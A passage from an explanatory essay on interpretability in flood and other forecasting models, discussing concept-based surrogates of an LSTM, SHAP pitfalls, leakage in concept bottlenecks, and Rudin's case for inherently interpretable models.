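Here p is the list of six probabilities, xₛ is the list of the basin's 51 fixed properties, W(xₛ) is a list of six weights and b(xₛ) is a constant. The weights differ between basins because the same snowmelt can produce a large flow in a steep, rocky basin and a small one in a flat basin with permeable soil. Another small network calculates them from the fixed properties:

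W(xₛ) = W_base + β × adjustment(xₛ)

W_base holds the average weights for all basins, and β is a learned number that scales the local adjustment. The constant b has its own average and adjustment. Training sets all of these so that ŷ comes as close as possible to the LSTM's forecast.

Suppose a storm hits two basins and the encoder returns the same probabilities for both. The numbers here are invented, and flows are in cubic metres per second. The three concepts missing from the table have a probability of 0.

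| | Probability | Average weight | Weight in a steep, rocky basin | Weight in a flat, sandy basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall-runoff | 0.2 | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| Wet-soil storm | 0.7 | 60 | 110 | 30 |
| Convective flash flood | 0.1 | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| Constant b | | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| **Forecast flow** | | **70** | **124** | **36** |

In the steep basin the forecast is 0.2 × 70 + 0.7 × 110 + 0.1 × 180 + 15 = 124. The same sum with the flat basin's weights gives 36. A single set of average weights would give 70 for both, which is far too low for the steep basin and far too high for the flat one.

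A duty forecaster in the steep basin could see that the wet-soil concept contributes 77 of the 124. If field measurements showed that the soil was dry, the forecaster would have good reason to distrust the forecast.

The example is simplified, because the same storm would probably produce different probabilities in the two basins. The LSTM receives each basin's fixed properties as inputs every day, so its hidden state already reflects them, and slope helps to define four of the six concepts. Levinkopf and colleagues describe a strict separation, in which the probabilities represent what changes over time and the weights represent what is fixed about the basin, but the probabilities depend on both. A forecaster therefore can't treat them as a description of the weather alone.

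### Fidelity on 5,203 rivers

Levinkopf and colleagues trained CACD on the years 2001 to 2014 and tested it on 2018 to 2020, using 5,203 basins around the world. They compared its decoder with two others that take the same six probabilities: a linear rule with the same weights everywhere, and an ordinary neural network that can combine the probabilities and the basin's properties in any way. They also rebuilt CACD with cruder concepts, made by adding up SHAP values over three broad windows. All the scores measure fidelity to the LSTM.

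| | Median NSE across basins | Basins above 0.7 | NSE with all basins pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear rule for all basins | 0.25 | 18.8% | 0.67 |
| Unconstrained neural decoder | 0.60 | 39.9% | 0.83 |
| CACD | 0.70 | 50.3% | 0.88 |
| CACD with cruder concepts | 0.24 | 10.9% | not reported |

The jump from 0.25 to 0.70 is strong evidence that the weights need to vary by basin. It also supports the central hypothesis that a short list of concepts can reproduce much of the LSTM's output if the river is known. But the test covers only new years on rivers in the surrogate's training data, so it doesn't show how well CACD would match the LSTM on other rivers.

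The comparison with the neural decoder is easier to misread. Levinkopf and colleagues report that their interpretable surrogate outperforms a "black box", by which they mean this decoder, not the LSTM. The test measures how closely each decoder matches the LSTM, so the LSTM itself would score 1. (Its accuracy of about 0.60 against the rivers is a separate figure.) The result shows only that, when six probabilities replace the hidden state, the constrained decoder matches the LSTM more closely than the unconstrained one did.

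Even that is a little surprising because, as Wang and Gupta point out, adding structure to a network can't improve its fit to the training data. Structure can help on new data by preventing overfitting, but a constrained model shouldn't normally beat a well-designed generic one trained on the same data. Levinkopf and colleagues attribute their result to overfitting by the neural decoder. If so, a smaller or more carefully trained neural decoder might close the gap, and they don't report the size of theirs or how they tuned it. The score of 0.70 is still good for a readable decoder, but the ten-point lead is weak evidence that interpretability improves fidelity.

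The fall to 10.9 per cent with cruder concepts shows that how CACD summarises SHAP values matters a great deal. Levinkopf and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing peak lag and concentration statistics, which separate short, intense floods from prolonged ones. This is plausible, but the cruder version also has three windows instead of seven, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from the missing statistics.

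About half of the basins score below 0.7, and some score below 0. Levinkopf and colleagues found that the basins below 0 were concentrated among rivers whose flow hardly varies. Their errors were smaller in absolute terms than those in high-scoring basins (a median of 0.14 compared with 0.51). The researchers conclude that these low scores come from the NSE formula, which divides by the variance, and not from a failure of the surrogate.

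This explanation is only partly convincing. A small error on a quiet stream is unlikely to matter for public safety, and such errors do lower the score sharply. But a score below 0 also means the surrogate's errors are larger than the ordinary variation in the LSTM's forecasts for that stream. Someone who wants to know why the LSTM forecast a higher flow on Tuesday than on Monday will learn little from a surrogate that can't reproduce the difference. The explanation also covers only the scores below 0, not the many basins that score between 0 and 0.7.

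### What the six probabilities carry

Forecasters can read the decoder but not the encoder, whose layer sizes imply about 18,700 coefficients and whose input is the same 256 unlabelled numbers that made the LSTM hard to interpret. They can see that the wet-soil concept contributed 77 of the 124, but not why the encoder gave that concept a probability of 0.7. The forecast's own SHAP values might help explain this, though the encoder doesn't use them to calculate the probability. Levinkopf and colleagues do not report how often the encoder picks the cluster that the SHAP values indicate. A high fidelity score wouldn't rule out encoder mistakes, because they train the decoder on the encoder's output, so the decoder can learn to compensate for those mistakes.

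The probabilities may also carry information that isn't in the concept names. Since they add up to 1, the surrogate's forecast is always an average of six fixed flow levels for that basin, weighted by the probabilities. In the steep example basin, the levels include 85 for rainfall-runoff, 125 for a wet-soil storm and 195 for a flash flood (each weight plus the constant of 15). If a second storm brought twice the rain but the encoder returned the same probabilities, the surrogate would again forecast 124. For the surrogate to reproduce a larger flood, the encoder has to shift the probabilities towards concepts with higher levels, even if the cause is the same.

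The clusters may partly sort floods by size, because SHAP values add up to the difference between the forecast and a baseline, so larger forecasts tend to have larger SHAP values. The linear rule receives the six probabilities and no facts about the basin, yet it scores 0.67 when all basins are pooled, which suggests that the probabilities contain a good deal of information about how much water the LSTM expects. Some sorting by size is legitimate, since flash floods may be larger than slow subsurface flows. Size can't fully explain the results, because the cruder concepts preserve the totals and still do badly in the typical basin.

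Concept-model researchers call this problem leakage, meaning that the concepts carry information to the prediction that isn't part of their stated meaning. If a rise in the flash-flood probability sometimes means only "more water", a forecaster who reads it as a sign of the flood's cause will be misled. Leakage also weakens the step from fidelity to understanding, because six numbers can be enough to rebuild a forecast without being six separate causes.

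### Which forecasts the surrogate can explain

CACD covers only high-flow days. For each basin, Levinkopf and colleagues select the 10% of days with the highest streamflow, because those matter most to the public. That is about 36 days a year, so many of them are not flood days. Because CACD leaves out the other days, the surrogate was not built to explain why the LSTM predicts that a river will stay low.

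The paper does not specify whether days were selected by the observed flow or by the LSTM's forecast. The difference matters for the two errors an agency would most want to investigate, false alarms and missed floods. A false alarm has a high forecast and a low observed flow, and a missed flood has the reverse. Selecting by observed flow would therefore leave most false alarms out of the data used to build the surrogate, while selecting by forecast would leave out most missed floods.

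Selecting cases by observed flow would cause another problem in daily use. A duty forecaster has the forecast but doesn't yet know what the river will do. Whenever the forecast was a false alarm, the surrogate would be explaining a kind of case that was rare in its training data, and the forecaster couldn't tell this from its output.

The concepts could be quite useful for investigating missed floods if the training data include such floods. Suppose snow is melting fast in the hills and the LSTM forecasts a modest flow. If the surrogate tracks the forecast closely and gives delayed snowmelt a probability near 0, the LSTM may have failed to respond to the snow, which gives hydrologists a good lead.

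Levinkopf and colleagues also warn of "interpretable misinformation", in which a systematic error in the LSTM comes with a plausible explanation. If the LSTM always overestimates spring floods in one valley, for example, the surrogate would attribute a high forecast to delayed snowmelt. Everyone knows there is snow on the hills, so the explanation would make the wrong forecast more believable. They propose presenting explanations alongside the LSTM's record of past errors. This should help in the valley, where the record would show years of overestimates. It would help much less in conditions missing from the record, where forecasters also have the least experience to check the explanation against.

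### Whether the names fit

Levinkopf and colleagues describe the six names as "candidate" labels and as a starting point for investigation. They chose the names from the inputs that dominate each cluster, and their hydrologist checked them against samples of the underlying events. This check is better than relying on SHAP plots alone, but the hydrologist is also a co-author, and the team reports no rate of agreement between independent experts. They leave evaluation by the officials who would use the explanations to future work.

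They argue that the main evidence for the concepts is functional, since a surrogate built on them reaches a fidelity of 0.70. This supports the clusters, but the names need separate evidence, because renaming the six concepts after colours, or swapping "delayed snowmelt" with "wet-soil storm", would leave every forecast and fidelity score unchanged.

Some of the case for surrogates comes from studies of what hydrological LSTMs store in memory. Kratzert and colleagues compared the ten memory cells of their small LSTM with the stores of snow and soil water that an established hydrological model calculated for the same basin. Several cells rose and fell with these stores, and one followed the snow particularly well. In a sample year, precipitation raised that cell's value and sunlight lowered it, but both had an effect only when temperatures were around or below freezing, which is how a snowpack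 should behave.

In a second basin, which had no snow, the memory cells tracked groundwater more closely than in the snowy one, even though groundwater contributed less to the river in the snow-free basin. Kratzert and colleagues could not explain this mismatch.

Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*. They trained one LSTM on 669 British basins, giving it rain, temperature, potential evaporation and fixed properties of each basin, but no data on snow depth or soil moisture. They then fitted probes to its memory. A probe is a separate model trained to predict a known quantity from a network's internal numbers. Theirs was a simple weighted sum, so if it succeeded, the information must already have been in the memory in an accessible form.

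The probes succeeded. For soil moisture, the median correlation with a standard reference data set was 0.85 in the top seven centimetres, 0.90 and 0.89 in the next two layers, and 0.77 in the deepest. For snow, it was 0.84 across the 33 basins where snow matters. However, a probe trained on all 669 basins detected no snow signal, because so few of them had much snow.

Lees and colleagues also checked whether the probes were finding something specific. When they gave the soil probes the memory from the wrong basin, the correlations fell from between 0.84 and 0.90 to between 0.68 and 0.76. They probably stayed high because British basins get wet and dry out at much the same time. Shifting the memory by 180 days reduced the correlations further, to between 0.26 and 0.63. The reference data come from a model rather than ground instruments, and the median correlation with satellite estimates of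 surface moisture was only 0.64. The results are still well above what chance or a shared season would produce.

So terms like "snowmelt" and "wet soil" are sensible for describing such networks. But a probe shows only that information is present in the memory, not that a particular forecast depended on it. An LSTM could hold an accurate estimate of the snowpack in April and still forecast a flood because of rain.

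The evidence also applies imperfectly to CACD. CACD's LSTM receives the water held in snow and the moisture of four soil layers as direct inputs, so their appearance in its SHAP values is less surprising. Lees and colleagues preferred a linear probe partly because a more flexible probe is more likely to give false positives by computing the quantity itself from unrelated signals. CACD's encoder is more flexible than a linear probe because it has two hidden layers.

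### How correlated inputs can distort the concepts

The concepts also depend on accurate SHAP values, which are hardest to ensure when inputs are correlated. To leave an input out, the usual method replaces it with values from randomly chosen other days, so the LSTM receives unrealistic combinations of inputs, much like TREPAN's invented cases.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested SHAP on artificial data where they knew the right answer. Each case had 20 closely related inputs, and in the abnormal cases the first five broke the usual pattern. A model learned to spot the abnormal cases perfectly, so a correct explanation should have ranked those five inputs highest. The usual form of SHAP failed to do this in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds when they had more. An alternative that fills in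 omitted inputs only with realistic values made far fewer errors.

They also showed that two models can behave almost identically yet receive different explanations. They trained a network to predict whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars, then adjusted it to reduce its direct dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5 per cent of cases, but the usual SHAP value for sex fell to zero. The realistic alternative gave similar explanations for both networks.

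The flood concepts can have the same problem because soil moisture largely results from earlier rain. Imagine two LSTMs for a steep basin where soil moisture exactly follows the rain of the past month. Both raise their forecast from a baseline of 50 to 120 before the same flood, but one uses only soil moisture and the other uses only the rain from two to four weeks earlier. The usual form of SHAP assigns all 70 units to soil moisture in the first model and all 70 to earlier rain in the second. CACD might well call the first a wet-soil storm and the second steep saturated runoff, although the forecasts and the state of the ground are identical. The realistic form of SHAP would assign 35 units to each input in both models.

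Both answers can be useful. An engineer worried about a faulty soil-moisture feed needs to know which input the LSTM actually uses, while a forecaster trying to understand the basin is better served by the even split. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that, for some models with perfectly correlated inputs, the two forms can differ by any factor, so a SHAP value means little unless its definition comes with it. Levinkopf and colleagues do not specify which form they use.

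CACD's time windows partly protect against SHAP assigning credit to the wrong day. If SHAP gives Tuesday's share of the credit to Wednesday and both days are in the same window, the net influence for that window doesn't change. However, the peak lag and the concentration do change, and Levinkopf and colleagues attribute much of their success to these statistics. The windows also can't correct a transfer of credit from rain to soil moisture, because CACD summarises each variable separately.

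Accurate forecasts don't guarantee that explanations of a neural network match the physics. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) compared such explanations with physical reference values in the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation test case for chaotic weather. The explanations agreed least with the references where the network's forecasts were most accurate.

It is unclear how much any of this affects the six flood concepts. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when two inputs are interchangeable, retraining a model from a different random start can reverse their order of importance up to half the time. They report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. Their preprint concentrates on tree-based models and overall rankings, so the figure may not carry over to clusters of LSTM forecasts. But the experiment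 they describe would suit CACD well, and Levinkopf and colleagues have released their code. One could retrain the LSTM several times, repeat the clustering, and check whether the same storm kept the same name. If the name changed from "wet-soil storm" to "steep saturated runoff" while the forecast stayed at 120, the duty forecaster would have no good reason to hold back a warning because one of those names didn't match conditions on the ground.

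## The case for forecasting with an interpretable model instead

If the duty forecaster could read the forecasting model, they would not have to ask whether "wet-soil storm" described what the network had actually used or was a name that another training run would have changed. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that public bodies should use readable models wherever a wrong prediction can do serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case, noting that machine learning developed around decisions where a mistake does little harm, such as which advertisement to show.

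### Rudin's three steps

Rudin argues that a surrogate that always matched the original model would make the original unnecessary, because people could use the surrogate to make the predictions. Any other surrogate gives some wrong explanations. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people can't trust them and therefore can't trust the original either. She adds that an agency that keeps both has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

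The claim that a perfect copy makes the network unnecessary holds for a TREPAN tree, which takes the same inputs as its network. It doesn't hold for the flood surrogate of Levinkopf and colleagues, which can't run without the LSTM even if the two always agree. Rudin could fairly reply that the unreadable part is then still in use and unexplained. Even when a tree can replace a network, the network may still be needed to build it. Craven and Shavlik could not have grown their heart-disease tree without the network, and it was more accurate than trees grown from the patients' actual diagnoses.

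The 90 per cent argument is weaker than it looks when applied to the models' outputs. Suppose a surrogate and a flood network agree on 900 of 1,000 decisions about whether to issue a warning. An agency that runs both models can see where they disagree and discard those 100 explanations. A bad explanation is also poor evidence that the network forecasts badly, and an agency might trust the network because of its record, regardless of the surrogate.

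Rudin's point is much harder to answer for the other 900 cases, where the outputs match but the reasons may not. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can use race to reproduce a score even if the original model never receives race as an input. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would fairly describe a surrogate that has passed only a fidelity test.

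The burden of auditing two models depends on how the surrogate is used. Bastani and colleagues used their trees to find a suspicious pattern and then tested the original model directly, so a mistake in a tree would have led to little more than a wasted check. Officials who read a surrogate's reasons every day are in a worse position. If the flood surrogate gives delayed snowmelt a probability near 0 during a thaw, the LSTM may have failed to account for the snow, or the surrogate's encoder may have misrepresented the LSTM. With an interpretable forecaster, only the first error is possible.

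Rudin acknowledges that surrogates can expose faults. She describes a medical network that had learned to rely on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of equipment rather than the illness, and writes that even an explainable model would have revealed the problem.

### Adding what the model does not know

One of Rudin's arguments for interpretable models doesn't depend on fidelity. People often have to combine a prediction with information the model lacks, which is harder when they can't see how the model works. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh that alongside the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Similarly, a duty forecaster may learn that a dam operator has just emptied an upstream reservoir. With a readable model, the forecaster can check whether the reservoir's level contributes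 to the predicted flow and adjust the figure accordingly. With an opaque network, the forecaster can't check this, so an adjustment may count the same water twice.

Rudin also objects to the number of inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If each answer has an independent 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, the chance that a questionnaire has no errors is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27 per cent. Flood networks use automatic feeds rather than typed answers, but a forecaster would still notice a broken sensor more easily in a model with ten inputs than in one with thousands.

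An interpretable model is of little use to an agency unless it forecasts about as well as the deep network. Rudin expects such a model to exist because of the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. When data are limited, many different models can fit almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to interpret, although finding it may be computationally hard.

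Rudin herself says "probably", and her argument should weaken as data accumulate, because more observations rule out more models. River-forecasting networks learn from decades of daily records in thousands of basins. Rudin is also most confident about data with naturally meaningful features, such as a count of previous offences, and a year of daily weather needs a lot of summarising to produce features like that. Only direct comparisons of simple and complex forecasters can settle how often her expectation holds. But she is right that people should look for an interpretable model, and according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, most users of machine learning never try.

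Rudin gives no single definition of an interpretable model, because what people can use varies by field. Developers usually make a model interpretable by restricting its form. For tabular data, that often means using few terms, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The designs that follow restrict recurrent networks and other forecasters in very different ways, and some leave much of the model unreadable.

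### Training a network to suit a small tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, keep the recurrent network but train it so that a small decision tree can copy it. Their method, tree regularisation, minimises

prediction error + λ × average path length

The path length is the number of yes-or-no tests a decision tree applies to a case before reaching a prediction. To calculate it, Wu and colleagues fit a tree to the network's current predictions, count the tests for each case, and take the average. If 80 of 100 patients need two tests and 20 need seven, the average is (160 + 140)/100 = 3. The parameter λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and a shorter path during training.

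Path length is hard to use directly as a penalty. Training improves a network through many tiny changes to its coefficients, which requires calculating how each change affects the penalty, but a tiny change usually leaves the tree as it was and occasionally rearranges it. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's coefficients, and use the estimate as the penalty. They continue to grow real trees during training to keep the estimate up to date.

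The experiments used gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. One data set covered 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 35 measurements an hour and five outcomes to predict. The measure of performance was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Among networks that a tree could copy with an average of two to ten questions, those trained with the new penalty scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than those trained with standard penalties. Trees grown directly from the data were noticeably less accurate.

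However, the network still makes the predictions, and the tree is a surrogate for it. On the sepsis and HIV data, the tree and the network agreed on 81 to 93 per cent of test cases, depending on the outcome. This is close to the 90 per cent in Rudin's example, so her objection fully applies.

One of the sepsis trees shows why. A clinician who reviewed Wu and colleagues' trees found the one for mechanical ventilation sensible because its questions were all about breathing. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, giving some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of death and some with organ failure a low one. This prompted useful hypotheses about variables missing from the data. But death in hospital was the outcome with the 81 per cent agreement (measured on a smaller version of the network), so the strange pattern may have been in the tree and not in the network.

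The penalty could be harmful in flood forecasting. The tree that Wu and colleagues extracted for an artificial data set tests only measurements from the current time step. A tree like that can't represent January's snowfall unless snow depth is one of its inputs, so training a network to resemble it would tend to make the network's forecasts depend less on that snowfall.

Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, address another weakness, that a single small tree may fit badly everywhere. They divide the cases into groups people already recognise and encourage the network to resemble a separate small tree in each. For rivers, the groups might be mountain and lowland basins. This would restore some of the local detail that the flood surrogate gets from basin-specific weights.

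### Deploying the student alone

An agency can avoid the mismatch between forecast and explanation by distilling the network into a surrogate and then forecasting with the surrogate alone. The explanation describes how the surrogate produced the forecast, so it is accurate even if the surrogate matches the network poorly.

Che, Purushotham and colleagues call this mimic learning in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (2015). They trained deep networks, including an LSTM, on records from 398 intensive-care patients, then trained gradient-boosted trees to reproduce the networks' scores. Gradient boosting builds a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds their outputs.

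The network's scores are useful because they give the student model more information than the outcomes alone. Two children who both survive are each recorded as 0, but the network might give them risks of death of 0.05 and 0.45, and the student can learn from that difference. With only a few hundred patients, this extra information could matter a lot. *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction* reports that its mimic models outperformed existing methods at predicting death and days without a ventilator in children with acute lung injury.

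This arrangement fits Rudin's first step well, since the network becomes unnecessary once the student is good enough. It also addresses her worry about having two models, because a doctor needs to audit only the one in use. The student can still inherit its teacher's mistakes, as the breast-cancer trees of Bastani and colleagues inherited an invalid input. But someone has a chance of spotting those mistakes in a readable model.

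A doctor can follow one small decision tree, but a boosted model can add up the outputs of a hundred or more, and no single tree explains the total. Che and colleagues call the boosted model interpretable, and it is more so than an LSTM. But a doctor who had to summarise the trees, for example by ranking the inputs, would again be reading an approximation of the model.

### Forecasting through named concepts

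A concept bottleneck first predicts whether each named condition holds and then makes its forecast from those predictions. Early versions classified images. A model might detect bone spurs in an X-ray and use them to predict arthritis. A doctor who noticed a wrongly detected spur could correct it and get a new prediction.

In *ConceptTS*, Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026) use a language model in place of the experts who normally define the concepts and label the examples. Their system forecasts fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) in Beijing for the next 96 hours from the previous 96, using hourly records of weather and five other pollutants.

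The language model is given a description of the data, summary statistics and profiles of typical conditions. It returns concepts, each with a name, a definition and a short piece of code that tests whether the concept applies. One concept, "is_calm_block", covers periods of consistently low wind. Jiang and colleagues run the code over the training data to label every example, so they do not use the language model again. They discard concepts that apply too rarely or too often. Code for the forecast period may not refer to PM2.5, since that would reveal the values being forecast.

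In the main experiments there are 20 concepts for the past 96 hours, 20 for the forecast period as a whole, and 50 for each of the 24 four-hour blocks within it. A neural encoder looks at the data and gives each concept an activation p between 0 and 1. The model then mixes two lists of numbers that belong to the concept:

c = p × e⁺ + (1 − p) × e⁻

Here e⁺ represents the concept when present and e⁻ when absent. If e⁺ is (4, 0), e⁻ is (0, 2) and p is 0.75, the mixture is (3, 0.5). Training fixes both lists, so p is the only part of the formula that depends on the weather. Jiang and colleagues chose this design to limit leakage.

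A second neural network, the decoder, turns the mixtures into a pollution forecast for each block. It also receives four numbers through a residual channel, a side route from the encoder that skips the concepts. This channel is meant for information that doesn't fit easily into yes-or-no conditions, such as the exact wind strength.

Even without the side route, people can read only part of this model. They can inspect the activations, but each four-hour forecast depends directly on 90 of them, far more than Rudin's seven, and the decoder that combines them is itself a neural network. They can still change an activation and see how the forecast responds. When Jiang and colleagues raised the activation for calm air in two test cases, the predicted pollution rose in both, which makes sense because still air traps particles.

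### The residual channel

Jiang and colleagues varied the penalty on the residual channel during training, then compared the full model's forecasts with forecasts from the concepts alone. The errors are average differences from the measured pollution, in micrograms per cubic metre.

| Penalty on the residual channel | Error of the full model | Error from concepts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
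| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The model is most accurate under the weakest penalty, but removing the residual channel then more than doubles its error, so a reader who relied on the concepts to understand the forecasts would miss much of what produced them. Under the strongest penalty, removing the channel hardly changes the error, but the full model's error is about 21 per cent higher than under the weakest.

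The decoder did badly without the side route (33.07) because it had learned to depend on it. A lack of information in the concepts doesn't explain the result, since the strongly penalised model manages 15.43 with the same set.

The claim that ConceptTS matches leading opaque forecasters rests on its error of 12.71, but the detailed evidence that people can interpret it comes from versions with the channel switched off, which have an error of about 15. An agency therefore can't get both that accuracy and that evidence in one model. It also couldn't expect an error of 12.71 in practice, because these experiments supply the true weather and the true levels of other pollutants for the period being forecast. With past data only, the error is 55.59.

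### Why the true labels made the forecasts worse

Jiang and colleagues also tested the decoder by replacing the activations in a trained model, again with the residual channel off.

| Activations given to the decoder | Error |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 15.37 |
| True labels | 23.33 |
| Random labels | 60.82 |
| Inverted labels | 99.66 |

The paper treats the jump to 99.66 as direct evidence that the decoder relies on the concepts. The decoder does rely on them, but it had little alternative, because with the residual channel off and the concept lists fixed, only the activations could carry information about a particular week to it. The test shows that the activations matter, but not whether they represent the concepts they are named after.

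Correcting the activations to match the true labels raised the error by about half. If an activation meant only "this block is cold", the correction should have lowered the error or left it unchanged. The model's activations therefore contained something useful for forecasting that the labels lacked.

Jiang and colleagues think the activations predict pollution better than the labels because they capture how cold a block is. The rules label a block only as cold or not cold, while an activation can distinguish slightly cold from very cold. On this interpretation, the activations are still about temperature.

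Concept activations can leak information that isn't part of the concept, because the encoder and decoder learn together and training rewards an activation both for matching its label and for improving the forecast. Suppose two blocks are equally cold but the second has more carbon monoxide, which tends to accompany fine particles. The encoder could give "cold" an activation of 0.90 in the first and 0.99 in the second. Both values fit the label well, and the decoder can use the difference to predict more pollution. Someone reading the activations would wrongly conclude that the second block was colder. A doctor or forecaster who corrected the concept by hand would also remove the hidden information, and the forecast might get worse for no visible reason.

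There may also be a more mundane cause, since a decoder trained on graded activations can perform poorly when given a full set of exact zeros and ones. Some concepts were also hard to learn. The encoder's AUC for "is_forecast_warming" was 0.599, barely better than guessing, so the true labels for that concept would often have contradicted the activations the decoder was trained on.

The published figures fit all of these explanations. To help distinguish them, someone could replace each activation with a rescaled measurement of the thing it is named after, such as temperature for "cold", and retrain only the decoder. If the error stayed near 15, degree would be a sufficient explanation. If it rose well above that, the activations must have contained other information. Until someone runs such a test, an agency should be cautious about reading an activation of 0.9 as a description of the weather.

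A concept can also describe the weather correctly and have almost no effect on the forecast. In one example, Jiang and colleagues highlight the concept "is_history_wind_anticorrelated", which correctly indicated that pollution had fallen as the wind rose over the past 96 hours. They present this as the kind of relationship that opaque models can't reveal. But when they froze every concept about the past at its average value in a separate test, the error rose by only 0.04, compared with 43 when they froze the concepts for the individual forecast blocks.

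They had seen a more extreme example in ProtoTS, an earlier interpretable forecaster that compares each input with a set of typical patterns. In their experiments, ProtoTS gave its 12 top-level patterns nearly equal weight whatever the input, and most of the information passed through an extra multiplier that came straight from the encoder. So a model designed to be interpretable can still learn to bypass the part meant to explain its forecasts. This weakens Rudin's claim that such models explain themselves faithfully, at least when they consist mostly of neural networks.

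The choice of concepts also affects accuracy. ConceptTS did worse than every model it was compared with on an electricity dataset. Jiang and colleagues partly attribute this to concepts that describe only short-term conditions and miss daily and yearly cycles. A flood-forecasting model built this way would need concepts that cover conditions since the first snow.

### Concepts with fixed meanings

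Leakage is more limited when training can't change what a concept means. *GeoPro-Net* (An, Zhou and colleagues) predicts whether a crime or traffic accident will occur in each square of a city grid, and defines its concepts with statistical tests. One test might check whether traffic in a group of squares is significantly heavier than in the surrounding area, and another whether it is heavier than in the training data as a whole. Each test returns yes or no and has no coefficients for training to adjust.

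GeoPro-Net then summarises the results by distance and direction from the target square, and compares the summary with a small set of learned prototypes. Each prototype's similarity score is 1 divided by the squared distance between the prototype and the summary, so a squared distance of 0.5 gives a score of 2 and a squared distance of 4 gives 0.25. A weighted sum of the scores produces the prediction. To show what a prototype means, An and colleagues find the training case that most resembles it.

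An and colleagues report that GeoPro-Net matched or outperformed opaque networks on most measures in New York and Chicago, though, like its rivals, it missed about three-quarters of the crime events. Its explanations are also incomplete, because they show only the most significant concepts in each prototype, while the similarity score depends on all of them.

In hydrology, the conservation of mass can give a model's memory a fixed meaning. Wang and Gupta build networks from units called mass-conserving perceptrons, each of which works like a leaky bucket. In simplified form:

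storage today = storage yesterday + rain − flow to the river − losses

Learned gates set how much water leaves the bucket. If the bucket holds 100 millimetres, 20 millimetres of rain arrive, 10 flow out and 3 evaporate, it ends the day with 107. This stored amount has a unit, unlike the numbers in an LSTM's hidden state, and it can't encode information about anything other than water. Wang and Gupta found that networks with at most two layers and three flow paths could predict well. They studied two basins in detail and ran a preliminary test on 513 across the United States.

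A hydrologist still has to work out what each bucket does, because Wang and Gupta let training decide this instead of naming one "soil" and another "groundwater" in advance. Their best design also lets the gates of one bucket depend on the contents of the others, as in an LSTM, which improves accuracy but makes the outflow harder to trace. The water entering and leaving a real basin also doesn't always balance, and in earlier work they found that letting a single bucket break the conservation rule improved its predictions of low flows.

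### Forecasts from systems an agency cannot retrain

In reply to all these designs, supporters of surrogates point out that, in practice, agencies often receive forecasts from systems they did not build and can't retrain, and have to decide right away whether to act on them.

Rudin's examples of the problem include COMPAS, which a court can't rebuild because its workings are a trade secret. Another is a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter, whose air-quality ratings Google showed during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models rated it dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin writes that we will never find out why it gave that rating.

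She proposes changing the rules under which agencies buy such systems. One proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder one would require suppliers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either could improve the models agencies can buy in a few years, but forecasters who have to judge doubtful flood warnings need help before then.

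An agency could also build its own interpretable forecaster instead of using the supplier's. This requires data and trained staff, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts who could do the work. Where a river has no gauge, there are no local flow records to train on, and a global model such as Google's may be one of the few sources of a forecast.

However, building a surrogate also requires access to the network, either to run invented cases through it or to read its hidden state. An agency that receives only finished forecasts can do little more than fit a simple model to past ones, much as ProPublica did with COMPAS, and it risks making the same mistake about the reasons behind them. Google's release of its river model's code in June 2026 should make better surrogates possible, but an agency with enough data and staff could now retrain the model instead.

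## The case for relying on tested forecasts without explanations

An agency that receives only finished forecasts may be unable to build a good surrogate, but it can compare those forecasts with what the river later did. Some philosophers think such evidence can justify relying on a model nobody can interpret. On this view, if a network has forecast well in conditions like those the agency faces, people can act on its warnings without knowing how it produced them.

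A record of past forecasts is a justification for relying on a model's predictions, and anyone with the gauge readings can verify it. This answers Levinkopf and colleagues, who object that decision-makers can't rely on opaque predictions for life-critical warnings without "verifiable justification".

### Unexplained treatments in medicine

Doctors have had good reason to prescribe drugs that worked, even when no one could fully explain them. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without fully knowing why it helps.

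Some well-explained treatments have done much worse. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations, on the theory that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many people also expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. When researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, they stopped the trial early because more of those taking the supplements were developing the disease and dying than in the control group.

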